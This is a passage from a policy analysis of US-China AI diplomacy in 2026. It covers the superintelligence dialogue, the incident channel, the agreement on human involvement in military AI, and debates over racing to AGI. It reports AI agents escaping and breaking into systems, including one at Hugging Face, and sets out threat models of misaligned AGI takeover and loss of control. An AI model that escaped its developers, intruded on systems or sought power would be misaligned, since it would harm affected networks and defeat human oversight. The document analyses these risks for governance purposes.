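| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreement on terminology | Both sides will say "super intelligence" | None listed |

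Apart from the terminology, the two texts are nearly identical, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording together. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so both texts should cover the same systems. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government didn't use it. Either Xi agreed out of politeness or the White House overstated what he said.

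Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define "incident". The Chinese text doesn't define it either. If the governments had defined the term, their different names for the technology would do little harm.

The order of the eight items on the Chinese list is a poor guide to their importance to Beijing, since AI is seventh and a reminder that the two countries were allies in the Second World War is fourth. After the eight items, the Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If an AI system set off a clash between the armed forces, this memorandum might be more useful than the AI channel.

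CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. China was more enthusiastic, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Trump accepted the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

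The Trump administration will discuss AI risk with China but opposes rules that would give other countries a say. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, and that the United States had asked the G20 not to govern it.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent raised expectations for the leaders' third meeting of the year. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to keep competing.

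On Monday, November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions also cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later for about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug.

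The main result for AI comes from an interview Bessent gave the next day, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers. He described the agreement in two ways:

- "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes."
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are quite different promises. An air-defence gun that fires at incoming missiles on its own would break the rule about "any military decisions" but not the one about major operations. So would software that defends a military network and strikes back when it detects an intrusion. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a war could begin by accident this way. Each counterstrike might be too small to count as a major operation until the exchange was out of control.

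Even the narrower promise covers more than the Lima agreement, because it applies to conventional weapons. But both governments reported the Lima agreement, whereas the account of Shenzhen is Bessent's. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026) reproduces the Chinese account, in which Xi asked the two countries to "prevent the security risks of AI" and keep AI "always under human control" but didn't mention weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of November 28, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

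BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement, on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This is doubtful because the article doesn't list any guardrails, and because it reports that the leaders agreed to maintain their trade truce, whereas AsiaOne's report suggests they left the truce for a later meeting. "Minimum guardrails" may just be another description of the military understanding.

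Trump sounded warmer than he had in September. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reports him saying that the two leaders wanted to cooperate on safety rules. According to BigGo Finance, he also said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest, without going into a specific definition.

### Has the dialogue met?

Officials have met at least once. In September both governments referred to the "next" exchange, which suggests that they counted the talks before the state visit as part of the dialogue. They promised to hold another in November. On November 17 EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described those talks as due. Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session.

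The dialogue has produced little that outsiders can check. Apart from the military understanding, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Neither government appears to have published a shared testing method. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

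An exchange of testing methods could do a lot of good if it happens. Chinese regulators could add American tests of whether a model helps with weapons and cyberattacks to the content tests that chatbots in China must already pass before launch. But developers can also use a good test of hacking skill to train a model to hack better, so each government will want to hold back its most informative tests.

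### What the incident channel lacks

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators compare the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The line between Washington and Moscow dates from 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. A 1971 agreement is a better model for AI because it told each side what kind of event called for a warning. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war.

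The AI channel has no such threshold. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good test case, because people all over the world download files from Hugging Face and, as far as is known, nobody intended the attack. The September texts do not settle whether the United States should have warned China. If the governments set the threshold too low, officials will learn to ignore the alerts, but a threshold that is too high may delay a warning until after the damage is done.

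*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, lists what the channel should cover:

- misuse by people outside government
- malfunctions and loss of control
- theft by third parties
- unintended effects across borders.

It would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels. That is sensible in principle, but in the first hours of an intrusion nobody may know whether an escaped agent or a foreign army is responsible. The governments would get more from the channel if they used it before they knew who was responsible.

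EconoTimes notes that public statements also don't specify who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. These details matter because a channel doesn't help if nobody answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon. The recommendations would reduce this problem by having officials exchange routine technical information between emergencies, so that they know one another and the equipment works.

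Agreeing on a response is the hardest part. The two sides might promise to reply within an hour and to delay retaliation while they compare evidence. But a government could attack its rival and blame an escaped AI agent. To rule that out, the rival would want to see the company's records of what the agent did, and those records might reveal trade secrets or flaws that hackers could exploit.

Suppose an American company's AI agent gets into a Chinese electricity network. Using invented numbers, a prompt warning from the United States would save China an expected loss of 100. It would benefit the United States by 10, by making a mistaken counterattack less likely, but harm it by 20 through embarrassment and lost secrets. A US government that counted only its own people's interests would keep quiet, because the warning would leave them 10 worse off, even though the two countries together would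 gain 90.

Repeated incidents change the result. A country that sends one warning and receives one gains 90 overall, and it would still break even if it sent ten for every one it received. The United States might expect to send more than it receives, because the break-ins that companies disclosed in 2026 mostly involved American models. But a government has this incentive to send warnings only if the other side is likely to find out when it withholds one and stop sending its own in response.

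The channel also depends on companies' willingness to report their own failures, because no federal law requires an American company to tell the government that its agent has escaped. Neither September text provides for warning anyone besides the two governments. The recommendations favour a two-country channel because the United States and China lead in frontier AI and a small group is easier to coordinate. That is reasonable for speed, but an agent that escapes from an American or Chinese laboratory could just as easily end up in a third country's hospital systems.

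### Which risks both sides treat as shared

The September texts refer to "risks" without naming any. Officials' speeches and the work of government advisers are more specific. A June 2026 report from Tsinghua CISS identified two dangers for both countries: one of them could misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation, and AI could help small groups or individuals misuse biology. University researchers don't speak for the Chinese government, but China's own safety framework also covers biological weapons.

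| Risk | American position | Chinese position | Named in an agreement between them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear weapons | Biden wanted human control | Xi wanted human control | Yes, in Lima |
| An AI incident that one side mistakes for an attack | Bessent wants to prevent misunderstanding | Tsinghua CISS raises it as a danger to both | No, but the incident channel could help |
| Misuse by terrorists or criminals | Bessent proposed a protocol | Xi's 2023 initiative calls for cooperation against it | No |
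| Loss of control | Bessent wants human judgment in command | Xi wants AI always under human control | No |
| Biological weapons | Government tests examine it | The safety framework lists it | No |

The two governments worry about many of the same risks, but they may agree on a phrase such as "human control" more easily than on its meaning. For a Chinese official it can include political control, while Bessent used similar language about military decisions. Neither leader has publicly agreed that a frontier model that might escape its developers' control should stay off the market.

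They also disagree about the race itself. In the RAND model from the start of this account, the danger arises because both countries accelerate, but Bessent argued after Shenzhen that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. An agreement for American companies to slow down would contradict that view, so the administration has looked for agreements that don't involve slowing down.

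### Narrow cooperation, or chips for safety?

The case for narrow cooperation is that some measures help both countries without changing who is ahead. Brookings argues that the United States and China can cooperate on the most urgent risks despite their rivalry. Keeping dangerous models away from terrorists is a good candidate for cooperation, because neither government gains if terrorists get them. The recommendations for the incident channel apply the same logic and would keep it voluntary and avoid favoring either country.

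Narrow cooperation reduces the harm from accidents and misuse but leaves both countries with the same reasons to hurry. If most of the risk comes from the speed of development, even a perfect channel for reporting incidents would mainly provide better warnings.

A wider bargain might do more. The United States could relax its chip controls, for example, and China could promise to test its models or delay the most dangerous ones. But American officials would struggle to verify Chinese restraint, though they could count the chips they delivered, and China could break its promise after installing them. In Gan's model of a pause, a leader who stops is safe only until the follower catches up. Selling the follower more computing power shortens that period and leaves less time to react to cheating.

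China might not want the trade. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy under licence, and that they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own. China might value better chips or the machines that make them, but the United States is least willing to sell those.

Xiao Qian partly blames Beijing, which had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue and so left the United States to shape much of it. She also warns that competition could overshadow the talks unless both governments bring their policies closer to their stated aims. The chip restrictions three days before Shenzhen illustrate her concern, yet Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI risk. This is some evidence that safety talks can survive a dispute over chips, but weaker evidence that they could do so if either country were asked for a concession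 it found hard to make.

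## Why did the emphasis shift, and is shared risk underweighted?

In 2026 the United States was willing to talk to China about AI risk but not to slow down because of it. American policy had changed direction twice, towards competition in January 2025 and partly back towards testing in June 2026. Other governments changed course on slightly different dates, which helps test explanations for the shifts, because a cause has to come before its effect.

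### Five explanations and the dates

The externality was the same in 2023 and 2025, so it can't by itself explain the change in emphasis. But it may explain which risks governments deal with first. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft formal model, notes that races push governments to take risks that also fall on their rivals' citizens and on neutral countries. When governments acted in 2026, they started with domestic risks. The American order of June dealt with attacks on American systems, and Britain's October measures dealt with British services.

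Changes of government seem to explain only part of the shift. They fit the American case in January 2025 well, since Trump had promised to undo Biden's AI policy and revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day. But the leaders at Seoul had left catastrophe out of their declaration eight months earlier, and Biden himself was warning about losing ground to competitors by October 2024. Emmanuel Macron was president when France signed the Bletchley declaration and when it hosted the vaguer Paris summit. Britain's new government promised stricter rules, then postponed them, reportedly because ministers didn't want to diverge from Washington. Trump was still president when American policy moved partly back in 2026.

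Lobbying is harder to test as an explanation for the shift because it never stopped. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American companies' talk of a race with China back to 2017. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg used Chinese competition as an argument against regulation in 2018, and opponents of a California safety bill did the same in 2024.

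The lobbyists gained more access in 2025. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had paid for a website opposing the Californian bill, and Michael Kratsios came from Scale AI, a military contractor. But the companies didn't all want the same thing. Anthropic favoured tighter chip controls, which Nvidia called "misguided". Biden's policy was closer to Anthropic's view and Trump's to Nvidia's, so lobbying may have affected how each president sought an advantage more than whether he wanted one. Transformer also discloses an interest, as its main funder works on catastrophic risk and supported research centres that influenced Biden's policy.

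The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's order. Trump had already promised to revoke it, so R1 can't have been the reason. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, later cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke the order. R1 probably had more influence on the Action Plan six months later, because it had shown how well a Chinese open-weight model could compete. In that plan, the White House wanted American open-weight models to become global standards.

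Visible danger best explains the shift in 2026. The June order came within two months of Anthropic's announcement about Mythos, and the September accord and the joint appeal by 20 leaders followed a summer of break-ins. Washington also responded specifically to hacking. The order's benchmark doesn't cover biological weapons, where the evidence had also become more worrying but nobody had carried out an attack with AI's help. Governments seem to respond to incidents much more than to forecasts, which is a poor way to manage a risk whose first serious incident could be catastrophic.

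Officials were worried about a dangerous model, but rivalry still shaped their response, which was to keep it from foreigners. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that studies internet policy, explains that the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone for 19 days in June.

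### The argument that racing is self-defeating

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. They begin by granting four premises that supporters of racing usually hold:

1. Developers can build AGI fairly soon.
2. Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
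3. A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is racing or is likely to.

These premises produce a prisoner's dilemma. The two philosophers then change the payoffs in three steps. The numbers are illustrative, and their ranking matters more than their size.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
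| Racing adds catastrophic risk | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings its own gains | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change rests on five ways that AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- AGI with the wrong goals takes over.
- A small group uses obedient AGI to seize power.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
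- A series of smaller disruptions leads to the collapse of society.
- People gradually hand over power to systems that each do what they are told.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think speed makes all of these more likely. Laws, treaties and institutions adapt slowly. If a race doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. A test that shows a model is dangerous is also of little use to a developer that feels unable to stop.

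The second change concerns what the winner of an AI race would gain. A small lead may not be enough to dominate rivals, and a large one is hard to keep when they can steal a model or sabotage a data centre. AI companies' security is generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale, and only the top level would keep out the most capable states. A rapid cycle of AI improving AI could create a large lead, but it would also make the winning system less likely to be under human control.

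The third change matters most. After the second change, a country gains no more from racing alone than from mutual restraint, but racing is still the better reply to a rival that races. A country with any doubt about its rival would therefore race. Once cooperation raises the value of mutual restraint to 5, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. The exact fraction comes from illustrative numbers, but the example shows how much depends on trust, inspection and enforcement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because a country that races gives its rival a reason to race as well.

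The two philosophers also consider deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. This would need less trust, but better algorithms would eventually let developers do without the large data centres that a rival could attack. If cyberattacks stopped working, countries would have to threaten missile strikes instead. The philosophers remain undecided about deterrence.

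### How much depends on misalignment

Of the five dangers, only a takeover by AGI with the wrong goals requires misalignment, so the other four would still support the argument if alignment turned out to be easy. To use invented figures, if a race gives each danger an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one is 9.6%, or 7.8% without the takeover. But if the takeover has a 20% chance and the others stay at 2%, the total rises to 26%. A government's view of misalignment can therefore matter more than its view of the other four dangers combined.

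The decision depends on how much racing adds to the risk. If AGI would be safe at any speed, racing adds no risk of misalignment. If nobody could control AGI however slowly it was developed, nobody should build it, and a slower race would only postpone the disaster. The argument is strongest between these extremes, where extra time would let researchers make AGI safe.

Rendall and colleagues rely more heavily on misalignment. Rendall's two co-authors are Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, so the papers aren't independent support for each other. The three describe three risks of a race: losing it, provoking a war and losing control of AI. A country that believed, even wrongly, that its rival's AI could find its missile submarines might be quicker to fire in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control potentially far worse than the other two risks, but admit that nobody knows how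 likely it is. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. That is a reason to take the danger seriously, though it is weak evidence about whether such an AI would succeed.

The payoffs above may also understate the case for restraint, because extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. But a country that holds back alone is safer only if its rival then slows down or takes more care, because the rival's system could kill everyone too.

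### Does talk of a race create one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the risks of a real race from those of describing AI development as a race. They warned that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Suppose American officials announce that they are racing China. Chinese officials then have reason to expect the United States to exploit any restraint, so they speed up, and a real race begins.

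Ó hÉigeartaigh later made a stronger claim. In a 2025 paper quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he called the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West and often by people who benefit from it. Some evidence supports this. Transformer notes that China's AI Plus policy doesn't mention AGI, and that the government has not pooled the country's computing power into one project, as a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require.

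Calling a Chinese state race to AGI a "fiction" seems fair on public evidence, though that evidence might not reveal a secret programme. The word goes too far as a description of the competition in general. China set out in 2017 to lead the world in AI, and the heads of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. A country can also compete hard for markets and military power without aiming at superintelligence.

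There is little evidence that talk of an AI race changes behaviour in China. At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, one Chinese participant said the opening line of the White House's Action Plan made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. The complaint is plausible, but it is only one person's remark. A year later Xi Jinping publicly warned about loss of control over AI, so race talk had not ended the discussion there.

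The influence of race rhetoric is easier to see in American politics. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how officials and companies use the race to argue against rules, because if every month counts, anything that causes a delay looks unpatriotic. In spring 2026, conservatives criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing on a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI regulation. The US government still agreed to a dialogue with China within weeks, so the rhetoric made cooperation politically harder but did not prevent it.

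Chatham House (2023) argued that governments may come to value ethical principles only as a way to get ahead. The Action Plan's research on controlling AI is an example, because the White House justified it on national security grounds. An army may be satisfied once a system is reliable enough to use, but controlling a more capable system could take much more.

### The case for staying ahead

Supporters of racing also make a safety argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would give the United States room to slow down at the critical moment. A country with a lead of a year, rather than a week, could spend six months on alignment and still finish first. Some theory supports this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.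 In the same model, spending more on safety can raise the risk because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

But the lead may be short. According to Abiri, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, finds that open models regularly catch up with the pioneers within a few months. A benchmark gap doesn't measure military power, and supporters of racing could treat the same figures as a reason to speed up. Even so, a leader that is three months ahead can't spend a year on safety and keep its lead.

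The leader must also be willing to use up its lead, and in May 2026 Trump refused to sign even a voluntary review that might have reduced America's lead. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to negotiate a safety regime from its position of strength. The United States tried something similar in 1946, when it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it. As Hatz recounts, one explanation is that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent.

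The argument that restraint only moves the risk abroad is harder to answer. If American companies stopped, Chinese ones could continue, and American customers might switch to them. The Internet Governance Project reports that businesses adopted a cheap Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.2, around the time Washington was restricting Anthropic's. A government that halted its own companies could lose the gains and its influence over how anyone builds the next system. This is a strong objection to a long pause by one country, but a weak one to a test that takes a few weeks or a duty to report a serious incident. Followers also learn from the leader, so they would slow down somewhat if the leader stopped.

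Delaying AI has drawbacks too. AI that works as intended could cure diseases, and people would die waiting for those cures. Safety researchers may also need more capable models, both to study and to help with their research.

Some officials doubt the danger. Transformer reports that Krishnan dismissed the prospect of AGI arriving soon as a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* dismisses one well-known scenario of runaway AI as "speculative science fiction". Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that governments already give hypothetical superintelligence too much attention while laws on labour and surveillance fall behind. A government that has looked at the evidence and agrees with such critics isn't ignoring the risk by not acting on it. The break-ins of 2026 make it harder to dismiss loss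 of control entirely, but they don't show that a catastrophe is likely.

Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, questions whether countries have to choose, arguing that the winner will be the country that gains most after subtracting losses from AI accidents. Suppose one country gains 100 a year from advanced AI but loses 40 to accidents, while another starts two years later and loses only 20. The more careful country's total catches up eight years after the first country started, then pulls ahead. This gives a selfish government good reason to prepare for outages and hacks, but the argument doesn't extend to disasters that nobody recovers from, where countries most need one another's cooperation.

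### The view that both stories are wrong

The Internet Governance Project rejects both the catastrophe story and the race story. It sees AI as part of a global digital economy in which American and Chinese companies depend on each other's technology and customers choose from both. It argues that costs and benefits cross national borders, so there is no national race to win, and that markets will limit AI as they limit other industries. The group considers the two stories contradictory because a shared catastrophic risk is a reason for countries to slow down together, while a race is a reason for each to speed up alone. It calls the June order "schizophrenic" because Trump praised light regulation in one section and set up reviews of models in another.

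The criticism of race framing is persuasive where it concerns trade, and many companies do use both stories when it suits them. But the two stories aren't as incompatible as the group suggests. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Washington wanted to stay ahead of Moscow and also wanted Moscow's weapons to be secure.

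Markets are less effective at limiting catastrophic risk. An AI company wouldn't pay for most of the damage if its system started a pandemic, so its prices and profits don't reflect the danger. If benefits and harms do cross borders, governments have more reason to agree on rules.

### Facts and values

Several of these disputes are about facts, though some are hard to settle before it is too late:

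- how likely misalignment is, and how much extra time would reduce it
- whether a lead in AI can become lasting domination, and how long a lead lasts
- whether China is trying to reach AGI first, and how it would respond to American restraint
- how much a given rule slows developers.

Better tests and research can help with the first, and the record of model releases can help with the second. Intelligence agencies may know more about the third than they publish. The fourth is the easiest to study, because the EU has imposed duties on frontier developers that the United States has not.

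Even if everyone agreed on the facts, governments would still have to decide how much a foreigner's life should count, how to weigh curing diseases sooner against a small chance of extinction, and whether living under a rival's domination would be almost as bad as death. Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm opposed the Californian bill, called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. His claim is partly a forecast of what China would do with its power and partly a judgement of how bad that would be. Someone could accept the forecast and still think it wrong to risk everyone's life to prevent Chinese dominance, particularly the lives of people in countries that had no say.

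### How to tell neglect from a low estimate

A government underweights shared risk if it takes fewer precautions than its own estimate of the danger would justify if it counted losses in every country. Its decisions alone may not reveal this. In the invented example, a government that put the chance of disaster at 1% would approve the model even if it counted losses abroad. A government that put the chance at 3% would also approve it, but only because it ignored those losses.

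Cheap precautions separate them better. Suppose a test costs 1 and would halve the chance of the worldwide loss of 5,000. The test is worth its cost to the world if the chance of disaster is above 0.04%, and to the home country alone if it is above 0.4%. A government could therefore justify refusing a pause with a modest estimate of the risk, but it would need a tiny estimate to justify refusing the test.

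| Evidence to look for | If the estimate is sincerely low | If officials underweight the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | They give an estimate and defend it | They avoid giving one |
| New signs of danger | They reconsider every kind of risk | They react only where harm would fall at home |
| Cheap precautions | They accept most of them | They refuse them or leave them optional |
| A verifiable mutual limit | They see little need for one | They resist one even after admitting the danger |

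The evidence that American policy underweights shared risk is mixed. The White House's Action Plan gives no probability of catastrophe and acknowledges that experts poorly understand how frontier models work, which is hard to reconcile with confidence that the risk is low. Krishnan's doubts about AGI don't justify that confidence either, since a model could help someone make a biological weapon long before AGI. Officials reacted quickly to hacking, but the June benchmark left out biology. Trump kept the government's testers and supported compulsory DNA screening, but he ended the duty to report large training runs and didn't replace it. Shared risk therefore looks underweighted where precautions would impose little burden. This doesn't show that the United States should pause AI development, which would depend much more on the disputed facts.

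Xi Jinping and the Chinese government's safety framework both treat loss of control as a real danger, but the tests that chatbots must pass in China leave it out. A low estimate of the risk is therefore a poor excuse for the omission. Slow drafting could be a reasonable excuse for a while, and the new standards will show whether it was the reason. In countries without leading AI companies, a government's actions are a poor measure of its concern about shared risk, because a government with no power over developers may do little however worried it is.

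A government could also race without underweighting shared risk. It might give full weight to foreign lives, believe the danger is real, and still race because it expects its rival to. But such a government should be eager for a mutual limit it could verify. As far as is publicly known, neither Washington nor Beijing had proposed one to the other by early December 2026.
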